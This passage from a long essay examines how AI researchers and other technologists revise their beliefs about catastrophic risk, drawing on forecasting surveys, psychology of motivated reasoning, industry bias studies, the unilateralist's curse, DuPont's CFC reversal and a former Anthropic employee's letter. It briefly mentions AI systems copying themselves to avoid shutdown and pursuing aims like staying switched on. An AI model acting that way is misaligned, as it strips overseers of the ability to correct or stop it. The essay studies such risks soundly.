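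So some people who were shocked by ChatGPT had probably under-reacted to arguments they already knew. But the shock could also be reasonable, because seeing a capability is evidence about timing. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. When you pass that point and see no sign, your risk rises to 10%. You are right to worry more at that point, even though you thought there would probably be no sign.

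The rise in this example is small because you expected the waterfall all along. It can be much larger for someone who did not. Suppose that in 2021 a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. Because of ChatGPT, the researcher then raises the first estimate to 90%.

Before: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

After: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

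The estimate has more than quadrupled, although the researcher thinks human-level AI is exactly as dangerous as before. This fits the rule if the researcher had earlier put the chance of such a shock at no more than 22% (2 divided by 9).

Bengio fits this pattern fairly well. ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain why he moved up his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, but not why he had done so little about a danger he already accepted in principle.

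Even people who followed the technical trends could have been honestly surprised. One reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. This trend convinced some people that powerful AI was close, but others argued that at that rate a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to stop, and progress might stop with it. According to the comment, the true doubling time was more like 6 to 10 months, and each increase in computing power produced more improvement than researchers had expected.

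A sudden jump in someone's estimate of a danger could mean that the earlier figure was too low or that the later one is too high. Carlsmith compares this to a fear of flying. People with the phobia know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate in advance, because they have no reason to trust the judgement they will make when frightened. He is inclined to trust his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement.

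The rule also assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, but nobody has. Sakharov's fallout calculation and the gene-drive models changed minds mainly by showing what followed from facts that scientists already had. Discovering such a consequence is a good reason to revise an estimate, even without new evidence.

### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

Individual stories cannot show how the field as a whole responded to ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers a few months before ChatGPT's release and again about a year after, asking nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two surveys.

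| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that people's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 10% |
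| Mean chance that human-level AI turns out extremely badly in the long run | 14% | 9% |

The date by which researchers expected AI to beat people at every task moved 13 years closer in 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Their median estimates of extinction risk did not change, and their mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell. This roughly fits researchers treating ChatGPT and GPT-4 as evidence about timing and little else. Hinton and Bengio were not typical of their field, because they came to think the danger was both nearer and more serious.

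The figures are rough. Researchers gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI for any reason, even though the first is one way for the second to happen. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the answers can't both be good estimates. The dates are just as sensitive to wording. Researchers asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers about 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. But both surveys mixed the two wordings in the same way, so the wording does not explain the change.

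The surveys also covered two groups of people, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, rather than following the same people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey in which researchers who had answered AI Impacts' questions in 2016 answered again in 2019. Their forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

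Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected a bias towards alarm, and that AI Impacts was partly funded by supporters of effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates. These points are a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the 5%. In any case, a constant bias towards alarm would affect the level of the estimates more than the change between surveys.

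Even after the jump, the researchers greatly underestimated how soon AI could do some tasks. In 2023 they thought AI was 22 years away from proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Three years later, Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks people who have published dates for AGI. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The reversals suggest that these people were responding to the news, or to one another. If they had been under-reacting all along, their dates should have kept moving in one direction.

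### Giving researchers the arguments to read

Many people who worry about AI think their colleagues would worry too if they knew the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

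Field's software chose the passage at random from four. Three were warnings by the software engineer Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. It was the control, since any effect of the warnings should be larger than the effect of reading something bland about AI.

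The warnings had almost no effect. After reading them, participants agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks were overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither shift was statistically significant. Even the most emotional warning and the *WIRED* article produced similar responses.

The study could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Most of the professional groups were smaller still. Field's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they fit a total of 86: 57 academics, 14 people from industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. His finding that safety researchers were much less likely than the rest to call the risks overstated is therefore based on about eight people, most of whom he had recruited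 through a fellowship on AI safety.

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

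A persuasive speaker can change the views of a receptive audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than most people. There was no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond that evening.

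### Months of argument

Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether arguments can change minds, and the Forecasting Research Institute has run much longer ones. In a 2022 contest described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, spent four months estimating the risks from various threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded accuracy and reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reports that their beliefs hardly converged and that AI divided them most.

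In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

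Each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance does not explain this result. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after people arrived.

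The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery.

The participants also looked for a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. The rule about future estimates helps to explain why. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% should see at most about a 1 in 80 chance of it ever reaching 10%. If they thought alarming evidence was likely, and knew it would raise their estimate, their estimate would already be higher.

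Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, so their reaction to it would be a fair test of what they said.

The institute's most recent panel results come from just before that attack. In the summer of 2025, it asked experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In April and May 2026, 264 of them answered again, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

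These averages don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point and 74% changed theirs by a point or less. All of them had lived through the same nine months of AI progress. A higher forecast did not necessarily mean more worry, because the question was about how much AI would matter, not whether its effects would be good or bad. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

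### Older scientists and new ones

The prevailing opinion in a field can also change without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers replace the people who disagree with them. Max Planck, the German physicist, thought this was how new scientific truths usually won acceptance. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by comparing the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while other researchers published about 8% more. The papers by these other researchers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

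The study counted papers rather than asking anyone what they believed. It suggests that outsiders hesitate to challenge a dominant figure, not that old scientists cannot learn. Research on individuals gives Planck less support. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age explained little of the difference between British scientists who accepted Darwin's theory and those who did not. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri found that older geologists tended to adopt plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

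Newcomers can change the average opinion in AI especially quickly. According to Grace and colleagues, the typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so at least half had started since the 2016 survey. That turnover could explain a slow drift in opinion, but it is unlikely to explain a 13-year shift in the 14 months around ChatGPT's release.

The replacement of older researchers by younger ones cannot explain Hinton's case, because he changed his own mind at 75. LeCun, who is over twelve years younger, did not change his.

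## How do employers, money and colleagues shape what technologists believe about risk?

Technologists who disagree about the same evidence often work for different kinds of employers. A toxicologist at a chemical company and one at a university may read the same rat study and disagree about whether the result applies to people. The job may have changed what one of them believes, or people may choose jobs that suit what they already believe. Most of the evidence fits both explanations, but a few studies can distinguish between them.

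### Uncomfortable beliefs

In the 1950s the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs, and that they reduce this discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, by changing one of the beliefs. An engineer who thinks "I am a decent person" and "my work may kill people" can give up the work, but it is much easier to decide that the work is safer than it looks.

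Festinger and a colleague tested the idea at Stanford in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The researchers then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who had told no lie gave an average of −0.45, those paid $20 gave −0.05, and those paid $1 gave 1.35. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas the students who got $1 had no such excuse and partly persuaded themselves that they had told the truth. If he was right, someone who took a job because it seemed worthwhile may have an even stronger need to believe that it is than someone who took it for a large salary, and that need can distort their judgement.

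Later evidence supports only part of this. In a replication by 39 laboratories, published in 2024, students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the view they had defended. But they moved about as far when the researchers gave them no choice about writing it, whereas Festinger's theory predicts a bigger change in people who feel they chose freely. So people seem to move towards what they argue for, but it is less clear that discomfort is the reason.

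*Motivated reasoning* is the broader tendency to judge evidence more leniently when it favours the conclusion one wants. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine caused a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the disease as mild. Kunda later argued that people can't believe whatever suits them, because they also want to feel objective and so need reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer. Wishes therefore have most influence where the evidence is ambiguous. Midgley could hardly deny that lead was poisonous after it had made him ill, but nobody had measured how much of it people would breathe in the street. Bengio's admission that he had been "looking the other way" to protect his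 idea of himself also fits Kunda's account.

### What toxicologists in industry believe

Toxicologists often have to judge from animal tests whether a chemical is dangerous to people, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology* and found that those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They called this "affiliation bias". Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put similar questions to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 British ones in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

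The table gives the share who agreed with each of two statements: that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's, and that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people.

| Survey and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: cancer in animals means cancer in people | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
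| Canada: animal reactions predict human ones | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in people | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain: animal reactions predict human ones | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| Britain: cancer in animals means cancer in people | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap on the cancer question was large in the United States and much smaller elsewhere. In Britain, about ten points separated roughly 116 people in industry from 82 in universities, and a gap that size would turn up about one time in six by chance alone. But industry toxicologists were the least willing to agree in all three countries, which would be a surprising coincidence.

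The three Canadian groups had almost the same confidence in animal tests in general. When the statement specified that a test had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by about half as much in the other two groups. British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, but not when a test had found cancer. Industry toxicologists seem to have judged the same kind of evidence more harshly when the result was bad for their employers.

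At least part of this has an innocent explanation. Researchers often give animals very high doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists thought that such studies overstate the danger to people because some cancers appear only at high doses. British government toxicologists had no chemicals to sell, yet their agreement also fell by 15 points.

Other answers suggest that people with different attitudes to risk had gone into different jobs. British academics were much more likely than their industry colleagues to rate suntanning and alcohol as moderate or high risks. Few chemical companies profit from suntanning, so their financial interests probably don't explain that difference. Women rated nearly every hazard as riskier than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the academics but 22.9% of the industry group. Slovic and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of an employer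 from differences in experience and background.

Nuclear waste divides scientists in a similar way. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or as business consultants. Biologists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the difference between employers remained after allowing for field of research. It therefore can't be explained just by universities employing more biologists, though it could arise because physicists who dislike nuclear power avoid working for the people who run it.

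Only an experiment can settle this, because it can assign employers at random. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They told some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. On average, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was wider on a test that required more personal judgement, as Kunda's account would predict. The experts had not chosen their side, so selection can't explain the result. An employer can therefore shift an expert's risk assessment within days, but we can't infer from this how much of the toxicologists' gap arose the same way.

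Comparable evidence about AI is scarce. Field's survey of AI experts had only about 14 respondents from industry, too few to measure a gap of even twenty points.

Some AI researchers have described the pressure openly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who had more than doubled his estimate of AI risk, said he would accept shares in the company. He planned to live in a way that left him free to resign or to see the shares lose their value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader objected that someone who evaluates a model's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe. Carlsmith's precaution keeps him from needing the money, but he could still want it. The precaution also doesn't address his colleagues' good opinion, which may matter to him more.

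### The certainty trough

People with the same employer can also differ in confidence because some work more closely with the research than others. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie draws on his study of how American engineers and officials decided that nuclear missiles were accurate. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them. For example, test missiles flew from California to the Marshall Islands, but missiles fired in a war would fly over the Arctic. Officers and officials who used the figures without producing them were more confident. People committed to a rival technology were the most doubtful. Senator Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers, made the unreliability of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

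MacKenzie drew this as a graph, with distance from the research on the horizontal axis and uncertainty on the vertical. Uncertainty is high among the producers, lower among the users and high again among the opponents, and the dip is the *certainty trough*. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) fairly criticizes the horizontal axis for mixing distance from the research with prior loyalties. Goldwater doubted the missiles because of his politics and his attachment to bombers, and would have doubted them however close he was to the research. The criticism doesn't affect the contrast between producers and users, since both groups wanted the missiles to work.

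Users may not hear about producers' doubts because the producers leave them out. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of people who build computer models of epidemics, quotes one who found it "very dangerous to say you don't believe this model" to a policymaker. Another worried that officials might ignore important advice if modellers were completely open about their uncertainty. Neither was lying about the results, but an official who hears the advice without the doubts will be surer of the model than the person who built it.

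The same thing may have happened to James Byrnes. Groves had told him that Russia had no uranium, while Szilard knew enough about ore to be sceptical. It could easily happen in an AI company, where a few researchers run a safety test, their managers read a summary, and the chief executive reads a summary of that summary.

The pattern has exceptions. Kehoe produced most of the data on lead in the human body and was as confident in it as anyone. Doubting a technology also doesn't always mean fearing it. An engineer who doubts a missile's accuracy thinks it may miss, which might make it less of a threat to its targets. But when a safety test seems to show that a model is harmless, doubts about the test are a reason to worry more.

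### Who leaves and who goes ahead

A company's staff can become less worried on average without anyone changing their mind, if the more worried people leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 engineers think there is a 30% chance that its product will cause a disaster, and the other 80 think the chance is 5%. The average estimate is 10%. If half of the worried engineers resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 8%.

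before: (20 × 30% + 80 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 10%

after: (10 × 30% + 80 × 5%) ÷ 90 ≈ 7.8%

Those who never applied because they thought the work too dangerous are missing from both averages.

This process has not removed worried people from AI companies. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, senior colleagues who were staying endorsed his warning. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) treats this endorsement as the main difference from earlier resignations. Some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. Selection there may depend more on what people think of the company than on what they think of the technology, since someone who believes that AI is dangerous but that Anthropic makes it safer has a good reason to stay.

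Selection also operates between companies. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that if several people each have the power to start a project that would affect everyone, and each acts on personal judgement, someone will start it more often than is best. This happens even if they all care only about the common good.

Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value without bias, but with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will go ahead if the estimate is above zero, which requires overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation. The chance of that is about 16%, so each developer has about an 84% chance of correctly holding back.

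one developer: 16%

at least one of five: 1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

at least one of ten: 1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 82%

With ten developers, a project that everyone would reject if they knew the facts goes ahead four times out of five. The developer who builds it is the one who made the largest optimistic error, and nobody has to be greedy or dishonest for this to happen. An interviewer who visits only that developer will find sincere people who think the project is safe.

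Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner has bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth, and so has probably paid too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. A developer could similarly ask why others who were able to build something have chosen not to.

A group could also agree to go ahead only if most of its members are in favour. With five developers, the chance that at least three make the same mistake is about 3%, compared with a 58% chance that at least one does. The rule would also rarely block a good project, since it would approve one whose true value was +1 about 97% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be much worse, because each would have a veto and the same good project would go ahead only 42% of the time.

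These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all the developers make the same error, the chance of a harmful project going ahead is 16%, however many there are. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. On the other hand, the model leaves out competition. A developer who fears that a rival will build the system anyway may go ahead even with a mildly pessimistic estimate.

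The model also omits the drawbacks of deferring to the majority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Sakharov acted alone when he let his essay circulate, and almost everyone with authority over him thought he was wrong. The argument for deference is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a self-spreading gene drive, because a single optimist can commit everyone else to the result.

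### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies also reverse their positions, for reasons as mixed as those of individuals. Thomas Midgley, who had put lead in petrol, also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs don't burn or poison people, so they replaced dangerous substances such as ammonia in household refrigerators. The chemical company DuPont became the largest producer of CFCs.

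In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. That year DuPont told Congress it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Like Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol, this pledge left critics to prove the harm while sales continued. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back the work around 1980. The substitutes would have cost more, and with no new regulation expected, customers had no reason to buy them.

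British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont came out in favour of international limits, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete ban. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators on 4 March 1988 that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the CFCs covered by the treaty.

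New evidence best explains the timing. The treaty was already six months old on 4 March, and DuPont's research on substitutes made no major advance in the next 20 days. The Senate ratified the treaty on 14 March, but nobody had seriously expected it to refuse. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had worked on the panel, so managers could hear about the findings from someone they knew and trusted.

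The evidence explains less well why the company could act on it in nine days. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The treaty was already going to shrink the CFC market and create demand for substitutes, which DuPont was unusually well placed to supply. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that this commercial advantage shaped DuPont's support for regulation. They may be right about the policy, but DuPont already had the advantage when Heckert wrote his letter, and he was still defending CFCs then. Regulation and substitutes made the evidence easier for DuPont to accept. The Ethyl Corporation, which existed to sell leaded petrol additives, had no such financial protection.

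### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Anthropic's stated reason for building powerful AI is safety, whereas DuPont's managers never claimed to make CFCs to protect the ozone layer. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, thinks this stated purpose made the risks of the company's strategy harder to see. He joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

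*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) says that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people. Zarkesh worries that people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good will see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

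He thinks this explains how the strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether it should make models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later, he writes, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites Anthropic's promise, since dropped, to pause development under certain conditions even if no rival did. Each step might have been reasonable on its own, since a company can learn that its rivals do not reciprocate. But every change he lists favoured going faster, which is what one would expect if the conclusion Anthropic wanted was shaping its reasons.

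His most original point is that Anthropic and its employees have an incentive to stay pessimistic about the company's competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so employees who came to think better of OpenAI would have to think worse of their own work. He had been proud of his work and found it "deeply unsettling" to think it might have done harm. He did not realize how motivated his own reasoning had been until he left.

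Coxon describes something similar. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»* (2026), a Russian-language summary of his posts, he thought many people at OpenAI had not yet grasped how serious the danger was. He thought people at Anthropic understood it better, and that this understanding trapped them in the race.

Zarkesh illustrates the problem with an exchange between the two companies in November 2026. OpenAI had published its models' pretraining losses, which developers normally guard closely, as a possible basis for common limits. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he allows that OpenAI may also have expected the measure to benefit it commercially. Amodei then published his second essay on pacing the frontier. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) counts 4,033 words in the essay and only one sentence about OpenAI's disclosure.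 Zarkesh found that dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), and he urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

Kaplan's favourable response, which included Anthropic's own loss figures, weakened this example when it appeared on 4 December, three days after Zarkesh last updated the letter. A company unable to think well of its rival would probably not have responded that way, although public criticism may have sped up the response.

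Zarkesh's argument also applies to his account of his own bias. He has given up a job and criticised his friends, so he now has a reason to believe that he was right to leave. Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, and IT之家 reports that these made him surer of his decision. The conversations may have corrected the bias he shared with his colleagues, or these new people may have influenced him as his colleagues had. His letter is good evidence that the pressure exists, because he describes it as an insider and praises the people under it. It is weaker evidence that the pressure, rather than a sound argument, determined what Anthropic did.

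### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company builds it, and that if careful developers withdraw, careless ones will lead. It also argues that a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, which are the ones that misbehave in new ways, and that governments are more likely to listen to such a company. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and, according to IT之家's summary, expects safety methods developed by the leading companies to spread to the rest.

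There is some evidence that methods spread between companies. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published something similar. Governments were pressing all three for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents in safety and transparency, and with making real sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. But he argues, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), that an example has little influence on rivals who do not trust the company setting it.

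Whether Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe depends mainly on how much worse its rivals are and how much it speeds up the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if a rival leads with no more careful company competing. A more careful company has an even chance of leading, and could halve the risk to 10% if it did. But its presence adds competition, which raises every risk by a fifth, to 12% if it leads and 24% if the rival does.

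company stays out: 20%

company joins: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 24% = 18%

Joining makes the world slightly safer. Now suppose the rival is more responsible than the company thought, and the risk if it leads alone is only 14%.

company stays out: 14%

company joins: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 16.8% = 14.4%

Joining now makes things slightly worse, even though the company is still the more careful of the two. Whether its existence is justified depends on its opinion of its rival, and it has a strong interest in that opinion. These numbers illustrate Zarkesh's point, but they do not show that Anthropic's opinion is wrong. Amodei and the other founders had worked at OpenAI and left because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Leike and Kokotajlo later resigned from OpenAI with the same complaint.

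Anthropic can reduce the conflict by supporting rules that would bind everyone, including itself, and Amodei has called for some. One reader of Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* took its message to be that "someone should probably stop us if they can stop everyone", and thought this position was defensible. Another wanted Anthropic to risk money on its commitments, for example by giving its investors the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years.

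## What keeps technologists from saying that they have changed their minds?

Employers affect what technologists say as well as what they believe. Historians know Joseph Rotblat's reasons for leaving Los Alamos from an essay he wrote forty years later, and they know how far Paul Berg's fears about recombinant DNA had faded because his unpublished statement survived. Others who changed their minds may have left no record.

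### How many doubts stay private

Nobody has measured how many technologists privately change their beliefs about danger. The closest measurement comes from psychology and concerns researchers who stopped believing their own published results. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", confident postures that she had helped to make famous. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to disown their findings in public and received 13 statements. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the project, which also surveyed scientists anonymously.

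Of the 316 scientists who completed the survey, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were not sure whether their case counted. The researchers asked those who had lost confidence about the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% said their loss of confidence was on the public record.

lost confidence: 316 × 0.44 ≈ 139 people

said so publicly: 139 × 0.17 ≈ 24 people

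About five people therefore kept quiet for every one who spoke. Those who did speak mostly used a later paper, a conference talk or social media, so someone reading the original article could easily miss the correction. The others gave these reasons for their silence, and could give more than one:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
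| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Coauthors might be hurt | 33% |
| No suitable place to say it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to say it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Uncertainty was a much more common reason for staying silent than fear for one's reputation, although people may not like to admit to fear. Julia Strand, who contributed one of the 13 public statements, had no such uncertainty. She had reported that watching a moving circle made speech easier to follow in a noisy recording, then discovered that a timing error in her program had produced the result. Her corrected paper reported that the circle made listening harder. Technologists who become worried about a future catastrophe rarely find such conclusive evidence.

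The survey is only a rough guide to beliefs about risk. Rohrer and colleagues advertised it on social media and on mailing lists for scientists, including a group devoted to research methods. People who had lost confidence in a finding had more reason to answer, so the 44% is probably too high. The 17% could be too high or too low for technologists. About half of the respondents who had lost confidence blamed questionable practices of their own, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. An engineer who is worried about a product may have nothing so embarrassing to confess, and has a stronger reason to speak if lives are at stake. But speaking could also mean losing a fortune or breaking a contract, which is unlikely for a psychologist who disowns an old paper.

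Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have doubts they will not voice under their own names. In November 2026, some told Axios about their fears anonymously.

### Looking like a hypocrite

People who change their minds in public may damage their reputations. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) studied how audiences react to leaders who do so. Participants considered politicians who had taken a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either moral or practical reasons, and later abandoned it. The researchers thought audiences might see a politician who gave up a moral position as hypocritical, as courageous, or as either one depending on the circumstances.

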